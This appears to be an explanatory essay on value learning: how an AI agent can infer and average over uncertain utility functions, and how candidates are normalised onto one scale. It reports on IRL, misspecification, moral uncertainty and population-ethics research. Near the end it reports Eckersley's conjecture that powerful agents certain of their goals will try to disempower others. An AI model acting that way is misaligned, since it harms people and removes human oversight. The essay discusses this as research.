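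A pool of infinitely many candidates can still lack a good one. Suppose the household's agent considers every weighting of improvements, x, and savings, y. The average of any such candidates is also a weighted sum of x and y, so the agent will put all 10 units into whichever has the larger average weight. This gives the household a utility of 1.00, while an even split would give 1.94. More evidence about the weights can't fix this. The designers would have to choose features that capture diminishing returns, such as 2⁻ˣ and 2⁻ʸ. They would also have to include food, because no choice of weights would make up for leaving it out.

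The largest pool a computer could use, even in principle, contains every utility function that a program can calculate. Designers who choose it don't have to foresee which features matter. But no agent could check every candidate, and even much smaller pools can be too large to search. To avoid a computationally intensive search for one complex function that explains everything a person does, Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observations into groups and look for a much simpler function for each.

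### Starting credences

An agent with a large pool also needs uneven starting credences, or it will learn nothing about new cases. Suppose the household robot's pool contains every way of labelling the 2³⁰⁰ states of the house as acceptable or unacceptable, all with equal credence. The owner labels a million states. Of the labellings that match the owner's, exactly half mark any given unlabelled state as acceptable, so the robot's credence that it is acceptable is still 1/2, even if it differs by only one teacup from a state the owner has approved.

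*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states that if a learner starts with equal credence in all possible functions, its beliefs about unseen inputs stay uniform whatever data it receives. In one of the paper's examples, about 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values for an unseen input. The paper adds that Bayesian theory does not specify which uneven credences to use, which leaves the choice to people.

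Designers often favour simple functions. They measure each function by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and halve its starting credence for every extra bit. A function that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of the other's credence. These lengths depend on the programming language. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every function, so real systems have to use rougher measures of simplicity.

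Starting credences can also come from data about other people, as in Chajewska and Koller's database of patients. That works when the agent's decisions resemble those in the database. A utility function outside the pool of candidates starts with a credence of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

### Choices as evidence

An evidence rule has to give the probability of each observation under each candidate. If the observations are someone's choices, the rule needs a model of how people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward function behind someone's actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats an expert's actions as evidence and calculates a probability for each possible reward function.

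In the usual model, people make mistakes, but they make costly ones less often. The chance that someone picks option x, if U is the right utility function, is

P(x | U) = exp(β × U(x)) / Σ exp(β × U(y))

with the sum taken over every option y on offer. The number β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best.

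In the three-option example, suppose a person who can have either A or B takes B, and β is 1. U1 gives A 10 points and B 7, so if U1 is right, the probability of choosing B is e⁷ / (e¹⁰ + e⁷), or about 0.047. It is about 0.9997 if U2 is right and 0.993 if U3 is right. Bayes' rule then changes the credences in U1, U2 and U3 from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23.

The result depends heavily on β:

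| β | Credences in U1, U2, U3 | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49, 0.39, 0.12 | 4.87 | 7.16 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.07, 0.70, 0.23 | 0.67 | 7.24 | 7.01 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.00 | 7.25 | 7.50 |

At β = 10, the agent switches to C, which the person has never had the chance to accept or refuse. One choice of B over A has almost ruled out U1, leaving most of the credence on U2, the only candidate that gives C any points. If the person picked B by accident, the agent has no good basis for such a strong conclusion. The designers have to choose β or give the agent a way to estimate it. Choices alone can't determine β, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

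The model also assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose U1 is right, but the person chooses B five times out of habit. With β = 1, the agent's credence in U1 falls below one in a million. More such choices make the agent more confident in the wrong answer, because it treats each one as independent evidence of what the person values.

### When the right function is missing

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so the agent can become almost certain of a candidate that predicts badly, simply because the others predict worse. Suppose two candidates start with equal credence and assign probabilities of 1% and 0.1% to an observation. After the observation, credence in the first candidate rises to 91%. A second observation with the same probabilities raises it to 99%.

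Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe this happening to a robot arm that learns from people's pushes. A woman pushes the arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot's pool has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm slightly, so the robot concludes that she wants it closer to the table.

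Their remedy is to estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. The robot works out the least forceful push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and then calculates

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the least forceful push))

where k is the number of forces the person can apply, one for each joint of the arm, and effort is the sum of their squares. Suppose the arm has seven joints and the push had an effort of 10. If the same change needed at least 9.5, β is 7, and the person probably meant to make that change. If an effort of 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.4. Someone who wanted the arm lower would hardly have pushed it mostly sideways.

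The robot uses this β to estimate the probability p that the push concerned a feature it knows, then multiplies its usual change to the weights by p. If p is 0, the weights stay the same.

Twelve people tried both versions of the robot on four tasks, such as getting it to carry a cup upright. The new version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour in the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct, and there was no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new version. But the robot only learned to ignore pushes it could not explain, and it did not learn what the people wanted.

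Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found limits to the method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the arm away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weighting. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when people tried to keep the arm away from their own bodies, it ended with low confidence in every weighting.

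But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. After one such path, the robot was confident that the person cared about the laptop. The method also gave unclear results even when the right feature was in the pool. The designers had defined closeness to the table so that the best path dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure what they wanted. All twelve demonstrations together pointed to the right answer.

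A larger pool makes a missing function harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that an expressive pool often contains some candidate that explains any one action fairly well, so the robot may mistake a gap in the pool for a little noise in the person's behaviour. It then needs many more observations, from varied situations, to find that no single candidate explains them all.

### Separating values from mistakes

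*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent cannot avoid making assumptions about β or human error by observing people for long enough and looking for the simplest combination of values and mistakes that explains what they do.

They suppose that the agent already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The agent has to explain the policy with a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if together they produce it.

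Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. Further observation can't help, since the agent already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

A preference for simple explanations rules out many strange planners in principle, but it can't rule out the exact opposite of the right answer. A rational person who maximises U2 makes the same choices as an anti-rational person who holds the reverse values and always picks the option they value least.

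| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice from A and B | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 8 | 10 | B | C |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −8 | −10 | B | C |

The two will make the same choice from any set of options. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R produce a policy, then −R produces the same policy when paired with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward function before applying p. The programs for these two explanations differ by little more than a pair of minus signs, so they are about equally simple. But the explanations call for opposite kinds of help. An assistant who adopted the anti-rational person's values would choose A for them.

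The consequence is just as bad for an agent that averages. If it gives U2 and its reverse equal credence, their scores cancel and every option averages 0, however much behaviour the agent observes.

Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the right one. In one, the person has no values and the planner just contains the policy. In another, the person is perfectly rational and values every action they take for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these are among the simplest explanations, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person's values and biases is more complex. They argue that it would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for a bottle of wine or a box of chocolates.

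Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion also applies to humans. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so the two researchers infer that humans share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The researchers call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set to build into an agent.

### Assumptions about people

The usual noisy-choice model already includes one such assumption. It requires β to be at least 0, which means that people are more likely to choose what they value. An anti-rational person would have a negative β. Because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves β × U unchanged, that person would behave exactly like a rational person with the opposite utility function. The requirement takes one line of code and prevents the worst confusion, which is mistaking one for the other. It is reasonable for most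 people most of the time, though an agent could not confirm it from behaviour alone.

It does not tell the agent which particular choices are mistakes. Researchers have dealt with some biases by describing them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues on inferring people's preferences together with tendencies such as planning only a few steps ahead. They also mention a project that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. These methods are useful if the designers have identified the right biases, but people disagree even about what counts as a bias. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the choices that Allais described, their subjects disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

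Beliefs also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An agent that already knows Ben hates anchovies has good reason to think he took the can by mistake, but it can draw this conclusion only if it considers what he believes as well as what he wants.

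An agent that could look inside the brain would have more evidence than behaviour alone, but it would still need assumptions about which brain processes correspond to values. It could also ask people, which might be more direct. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed that an AI first learn how a person wants to live while they work out their values, with suitable help and protection, and only then learn the values they arrive at. The author replied that this assumes people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter admitted to being "almost certainly" wrong about that too. The author thought the method might still give a utility function close enough to the right one to produce a very good future.

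### Cases the evidence does not cover

Even flawless evidence may fail to distinguish between two candidates. Soares illustrates this with an old story about a program trained to find tanks hidden in pictures of woods. The photographers had taken the pictures without tanks on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one. The program did very well on pictures held back from training and badly on new ones, because it had learned to measure brightness.

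He then imagines a designer who trains a value learner on examples of happy people, rated high, and pointless suffering, rated low. The simplest pattern in these examples may be that human-shaped things that claim to be happy are valuable. The designer would probably not think to include low-rated examples of happy-looking animatronic figures, since no person needs to be told that such figures don't count. Soares calls such mistakes "unforeseen inductions".

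When two candidates agree about every example, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their credences unchanged. If "happy-looking objects" takes 20 fewer bits to define than "happy people", an agent that favours simplicity will prefer it by about a million to one, however many ordinary examples it sees. A single rated example of an animatronic figure could reverse this preference, but someone has to realise that the example is needed.

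Soares would therefore like the agent to find the dimensions that its data do not settle and to ask about them. This is hard because almost any data set leaves a huge number of dimensions open. In his example, a system spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy people need brains, its programmers have lost interest.

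An averaging agent could rank its questions by how much the answers would improve its decisions, as the medical program of Chajewska and colleagues did. But if its starting credences make people as likely to care about wind as about brains, it may rank questions about the two equally. The agent needs a rough idea of what people are like before it can ask sensible questions. Soares suggests studying how humans learn concepts from a few examples. He also notes that a system with a good enough model of its operators might already have the information it needs, but its designers would have to make it use that information in exactly the right way.

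### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks that agents could learn what people want in many untested cases without asking. He has never had a chance to show that he dislikes scorpions in his bedroom, and he knows nothing about the habits of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want scorpions in his or her bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

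Statistical methods can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band from the tastes of other listeners. But they need precedents, and there are none for new technologies or new kinds of catastrophe. de Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things only because of what they lead to. In his main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

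V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens minus the expected value from x if o does not happen, calculated with the person's own probabilities. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. If she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, its value to her is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she thinks she is already immune, its value to her is 0.

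An agent can use these links in both directions. When it sees Miriam get the vaccine, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and use that to predict what she would think of a new treatment. A program that treated vaccination as rewarding in itself might keep arranging vaccinations for her after the flu had disappeared.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives a legal example of why the reasons behind people's preferences matter. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little, and air travel became practical. An agent that knew people wanted ownership to extend upwards, but not why, could not have predicted the decision.

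Both authors object that utility functions obscure people's reasons for valuing things. This objection is only partly fair, because a utility function over complete outcomes would already give every world with aeroplanes a score. But the agent can infer little about those scores from evidence that predates aeroplanes unless it knows why people valued what they did. Designers could build this knowledge into the agent's starting credences by favouring functions in which a few basic values explain many particular preferences.

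De Font-Reaulx's paper presents an argument but doesn't test a working system. It makes a good case that agents could predict people's attitudes to disasters, which harm nearly everything anyone values. It helps less when a new technology forces people to trade one basic value against another, since the agent has to learn those basic values from another source. The paper also leaves open what an agent should do about false beliefs. If someone smokes only because they wrongly think it harmless, the agent could help them get what they want now or what they would want if they knew the facts.

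### Indirect criteria

Bostrom discusses how designers could settle such questions without knowing the answers, by giving the agent a criterion that identifies the right utility function without describing it. He imagines writing a set of values on paper, sealing it in an envelope, and telling the agent to realise whatever values the paper describes. The agent can look for clues and form credences about what is in the envelope, although nobody has programmed those values into the agent.

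For human values there is no envelope, so the criterion has to refer to something else. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". Under this criterion, the smoker's present wish would be evidence of what they would want if they knew the facts, and the agent might reasonably give that evidence little weight. Bostrom considers an alternative, which is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it find out what that is.

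A criterion of this kind can be very short in English, but it may not identify a single function. Several commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* worry that a person's considered goals depend on which moral arguments they hear first. One commenter suspects that they would have different values if they had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after. If the order does matter, designers who rely on better-informed wishes would have to specify which information comes first, or let the agent average over the possible results.

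Learning values shrinks the specification problem because designers no longer have to know what people value in every case. They still need a pool of candidates that includes something close to the right utility function, and an evidence rule that usually points towards it. But a mistake in the evidence rule can do more damage than one wrong score in a utility function, since it affects everything the agent learns from then on.

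## Putting the candidates on one scale

The three-option example assumed that U1, U2 and U3 share a scale. If the designer multiplies every score in U2 by ten, U2 still ranks all options and gambles as before, but the averages change.

| | U1 (0.6) | U2 × 10 (0.3) | U3 (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 7 | 80 | 5 | 28.7 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30.0 |

The agent now picks C instead of B. It picks A if the designer multiplies U2 by less than about 0.54, C if the multiplier is above about 7.8, and B in between. The designer can therefore get any of the three options by choosing a unit for U2, without changing the agent's preferences or credences.

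The zero points matter less. Adding 100 to every score in U2 raises all three averages by 30 and does not change their order, as long as the agent's credences do not depend on which option it picks.

### An agreed best and worst outcome

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when averaging over utility functions leads to sensible decisions. Averaging is sound if all the candidates have the same best and worst outcomes, and if getting the best instead of the worst matters equally whichever candidate is right. The designer can then set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 in every candidate. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls these the "anchor outcomes" and describes this scaling as customary.

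A program books holidays for a client who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. It gives equal credence to two candidate utility functions, which both set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. One values Bangkok at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. The average is 0.5, so the program should treat Bangkok as equal to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. If it can get the client a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, it should choose that over Bangkok.

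Candidates that agree on the best and worst outcomes may still not share a scale. Suppose the gap between Cardiff and Amsterdam is worth ten times as much to a client who values Bangkok at 0.75 as to one who values it at 0.25. With the first client's values multiplied by ten, Bangkok averages (7.5 + 0.25) / 2, or about 3.9, and the 60% chance of Cardiff averages (6 + 0.6) / 2 = 3.3, so the program should book Bangkok. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) assumes that the utility functions in its database run from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the worst outcome need not have the same value for everyone.

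The three-option example doesn't even meet the first part of the condition, because A is best under U1, C under U2 and B under U3.

### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers of moral uncertainty call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) imagines that Raphael can use a pill to relieve either Martha's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain. He is unsure whether human suffering matters more than animal suffering. To average over the two views, he has to know how the loss from helping the donkey, if human suffering does matter more, compares with the loss from helping Martha, if it doesn't.

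Even within one moral theory, a claim such as "saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte" needs an explanation. Riedener takes it to mean that saving ten people like Edward would be as good as saving thirty-seven like Charlotte. But this compares outcomes within a single theory, so it does not show how to convert one theory's values into another's. Riedener defends averaging, but cites several philosophers who doubt that such a conversion exists, including Edward Gracely, who called comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless".

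A designer might fix the exchange rate between two theories by using a case on which they seem to agree. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show how much depends on the case chosen. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the mean. Suppose the designer assumes that the two theories agree about worlds with one person in them, and the agent is considering a policy that would quadruple a population of eight billion but halve its average wellbeing from 1 to 0.5. The policy is a loss of 0.5 under the average theory and a gain of eight billion under the total theory. An agent that weights these scores by its credences and adds them will adopt the policy unless its credence in the total theory is below about one in sixteen billion. If the designer instead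 assumes that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory determines nearly every real decision.

### Equal ranges or equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues study methods that set the scale from the scores themselves. Range normalisation, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories, makes the gap between the best and worst scores the same for every candidate. The designer subtracts the candidate's lowest score from each of its scores and divides by the gap, so U3's scores of 0, 5 and 0 become 0, 1 and 0. Variance normalisation makes the spread of the scores the same for every candidate. The designer subtracts the candidate's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. U1 has a mean of 5.67 and a standard deviation of 4.19, so its 10 for A becomes 1.03.

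| | Average with equal ranges | Average with equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Both methods choose B, and they still do if the designer first multiplies U2 by ten.

Range normalisation is easy to apply because it needs only each candidate's highest and lowest scores, but it ignores how the other scores are distributed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the absolutist scale has only two levels, permitted and forbidden. Once both scales have the same length, a single lie is as bad as going from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, and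 this would still hold if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory less weight. Most options lie near the middle of the utilitarian scale, so its standard deviation is small compared with its range, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves ordinary differences larger than dividing by the range would. But this may not be enough to make lying the better choice for Sophie. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and a lie would save four relatives. Permitted and forbidden acts are then two standard deviations apart, so lying loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Saving the relatives adds 0.99 × 4 / s, where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian scale, measured in lives. Sophie should lie only if s is below 198, which is very small for a scale that spans twenty billion lives.

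Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for variance mainly from the principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. A function that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, so they measure a function's say by its distance from the nearest such function. For U1, the nearest one gives every option 5.67. If we treat the three scores as coordinates, the distance is √(4.33² + 1.33² + 5.67²), or about 7.3. It is about 7.5 for U2 and 4.1 for U3. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal variances give equal say. They also derive the method from the requirement that a tiny increase in credence in any theory improve the agent's decisions by the same expected amount, as measured by that theory.

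The first argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary geometrical way. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, equal say leads to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the ordinary measure is the most natural. They are more confident in rejecting some other statistics, such as the gap between a function's highest score and its mean. Suppose one function gives nine options a score of 0 and a tenth −10, and another gives nine options 0 and a tenth +10. The gap is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, so normalising by this gap would make the first nine times as influential, although the two are mirror images.

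Both range and variance normalisation also depend on which options the designer counts. If only A and B are available, each candidate has just two scores, so under either method the agent picks the option with more credence behind it. This is A, by 0.6 to 0.4. When C becomes available, the agent switches to B, even though it does not pick C. Similar effects can make an agent's choices cycle, so that it picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

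Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the scale once, over all the options the agent might ever face, using the agent's initial probabilities of facing them. This also allows a decision to matter more under one theory than under another, as a decision about lying does under Kant's ethics. They admit that this method is hard to apply, because few people know where an option stands among all possible options. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators, their joint search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense", because no method was clearly the best.

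### Huge stakes and tiny credences

Suppose the agent in the three-option example gives a credence of 0.001 to a fourth candidate, U4, which scores B at −10,000 and the other options at 0. The other credences shrink slightly so that the total stays at 1. B's average falls from 7.1 to about −2.9, and the agent picks A because of a candidate that it considers 99.9% likely to be wrong.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone who is almost sure of utilitarianism but has 0.0001% credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

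Small chances of very bad results should sometimes decide what we do. A person who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a meal contains a deadly poison should not eat it. But that person knows roughly how bad death is compared with missing a meal, whereas U4's −10,000 may reflect only the unit its designer happened to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that equal say treats theories as if, like people, they deserved fairness, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps its scores should stay small. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say tells us anything about how theories compare.

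The designer could instead limit how extreme any score can be. With a floor of −100, B's average is about 7.0, and the agent picks B again. But the agent now scores all disasters beyond the floor the same. If U4 is right and subtracts one point for each death, the agent treats 10,000 deaths as no worse than 100. If it became certain of U4, it would accept a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, which scores −50, to avoid 60 certain deaths, which score −60.

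### Choosing without adding scores

Voting needs no common scale if it uses only each candidate's ranking of the options. A majority vote weighted by credence selects A, because U1 has a credence of 0.6. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, and half a point for a tie. Weighted by credence, A gets 1.25 points, B gets 1.1 and C gets 0.65. A wins again, because the count includes B's second place under U1 but not its score of 7 out of 10.

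The agent could also choose a candidate at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and follow it. It would then pick B, the compromise, only 10% of the time. More seriously, an agent that repeats the lottery will eventually follow its worst candidates. If it gives 0.1% credence to a candidate that favours a catastrophe, and can cause the catastrophe at every step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand steps.

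In a "moral parliament", an idea that Bostrom discussed in 2009, each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what the agent will do. One way to predict the result is John Nash's bargaining solution. It selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, here with each gain raised to the power of the candidate's credence. Suppose the agent does nothing if talks fail, and doing nothing scores 0 under all three candidates. A and C then have a product of 0, because both score 0 under U3. B's product is 7⁰·⁶ × 8⁰·³ × 5⁰·¹, or about 7.0. Multiplying U2 by ten roughly doubles B's product and leaves the other two at 0, so B still wins.

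The bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. If the agent would then do A, no deal is possible, because every other option scores lower under U1. Bargaining is still a way to choose weights. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that, apart from ties, any outcome that cannot be improved under one function without making it worse under another maximises some weighted sum of the functions.

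The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, under which an option is admissible if it is best under at least one weighting of the candidates. Changing a candidate's units doesn't change which options pass, since a different weighting can compensate. In the three-option example, A, B and C are all admissible. The rule excludes only D, which combines half of A with half of C and never beats B. The rule avoids assuming an exchange rate that nobody knows, but it doesn't settle which admissible option the agent should choose. Levi allowed further tests for that, such as which option has the least bad worst case.

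When outcomes are sums of money, the money itself can provide a common scale. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva model people who seem unsure which of several utility functions to use. For each function, a person in the model finds the guaranteed sum that is exactly as good as a gamble, then values the gamble at the smallest of these sums. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the guaranteed sum is $50 if utility equals the number of dollars and $25 if it equals the square root of that number, so the person values the gamble at $25. Rescaling either utility function changes neither sum. However, the method ignores the person's credences in the candidate functions, and outcomes such as a lie or a broken promise often have no agreed price.

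### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents to act on two moral theories at once. They built four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit some number of people unless the agent intervenes. In the classic version, the agent can divert it onto a track with one person. Their utilitarian theory subtracts a point for every person harmed, and their deontological theory subtracts points only for harm the agent causes. The designers fix the agent's credence in each theory in advance.

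Ecoffet and Lehman first multiplied each theory's score for an act by the agent's credence in that theory, then added the results. Suppose five people will die if the agent does nothing and one will die if it diverts the trolley. If diverting loses one point under the deontological theory, the agent should divert when its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. If diverting loses ten points, the threshold rises to 71%, even though the deontological theory ranks the two acts the same way in both cases.

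They then tested two voting rules. In "Nash voting", each theory has its own neural network and an equal budget of votes. At each step, the networks spend votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. The networks learn to spend their budgets in whatever way gets their own theory the best results. "Variance voting" fixes the votes instead. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

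Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score the theory predicts if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. μᵢ(s) is the mean of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures the typical spread around that mean across the situations the agent meets.

| World | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | The theory with more credence wins, however many people are at risk | The agent diverts the trolley more readily as X grows |
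| Double: the agent can also push a man onto the track, and diverting harms two people | It almost never compromises by diverting | It diverts when the credences are close |
| Guard: the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man | It rarely lies without then pushing | It rarely lies without then pushing |
| Doomsday: the agent can also harm a very large number of people | The extra option makes no difference | The extra option often changes the choice from diverting to doing nothing |

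Nash voting ignores the stakes in the classic world because a network with only one decision has no reason to save votes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the networks saved some of their votes if few people were at risk in the first. The doomsday world shows the weakness of variance voting. Neither theory favours doomsday, but its utilitarian score of −300 increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that differences among the others count for less. The same flaw makes the agent in the three-option example switch from A to B when C appears.

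The guard world tests planning. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories' predictions with Q-learning, a standard method, the agent often lied to the guard and then failed to push the man, which neither theory recommends. Q-learning had computed the utilitarian prediction as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. They corrected this by basing each theory's predictions on what the combined agent would actually do.

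They also found that the result can depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose votes equal the square root of the budget, and budgets are proportional to credences. Utilitarianism, with 60% credence, beats deontology, with 40%, by 0.77 votes to 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, the two versions together get 0.89 votes and win, although their preferences have not changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving all theories the same budget and multiplying their votes by the credences afterwards.

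These experiments are demonstrations more than measurements, because Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once and, when training was unstable, chose the plot they thought best represented the result. But the trade-off between the two rules has a mathematical basis. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any deterministic voting rule has at least one of three defects: it sometimes picks an option when every voter prefers another, it can change its choice when an irrelevant option appears, or it always follows one voter.

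### Whether to have a single ranking at all

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He relies on theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible principles conflict. An example starts with a thousand very happy people, each with a wellbeing of 100.

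1. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. This makes things no worse.
2. Give everyone 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
4. Return to the original thousand. This is at least as good, because some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

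The sequence ends with the population it started with, but step 3 was a strict improvement, so that population would have to be better than itself. Therefore, no utility function can satisfy all four principles. The average of the candidates is also a utility function, so it must violate at least one principle, even if each candidate violates a different one.

Eckersley proposes that a system could instead leave some comparisons undecided or assign a probability to each one. In the first case, it would have to leave at least two of the four open, because any three determine the fourth. In the second, every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/4. For a cycle with n + 1 steps, this lower bound is 1/(n + 1).

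A system with such probabilities could take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask a person. In the three-option example, A is most likely to be best, with 60% against 30% for C. If the required margin is 20 percentage points, the system picks A, and if it is 40, the system asks. This rule ignores how much better one option is than another, so the system never picks B on its own.

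Some philosophers respond by rejecting the fourth principle and accepting that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a machine while people disagree so much about it. A machine could instead try to learn the answer from people, but Eckersley argues that the conflict would reappear in their judgements, and that any complete ranking the machine learned would still violate one of the principles.

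He has a harder time answering the reply that a system has to do something. He concedes that any way of choosing will sometimes violate a principle, even if only by doing nothing. He claims only that the violations will not systematically favour the same objectives. An agent that averages could also get some of the benefit of caution, because it still has the candidates' separate scores and could ask a person when those scores conflict.

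Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will try to disempower others in almost all cases, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. These predictions can conflict for an agent that averages with fixed credences, because it is uncertain about its goal but behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of the averaged function.

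## How uncertainty about values changes what the agent chooses

An agent that averages over candidate utility functions, weighted by fixed credences, acts like an agent with one utility function. But if evidence can change its credences, it may have reason to ask questions or to let people stop it.

### What an answer is worth

In the three-option example, with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent picks B and expects 7.1 points. Suppose it could first learn for certain which candidate is right. It would then pick A under U1, C under U2 and B under U3, for an average of

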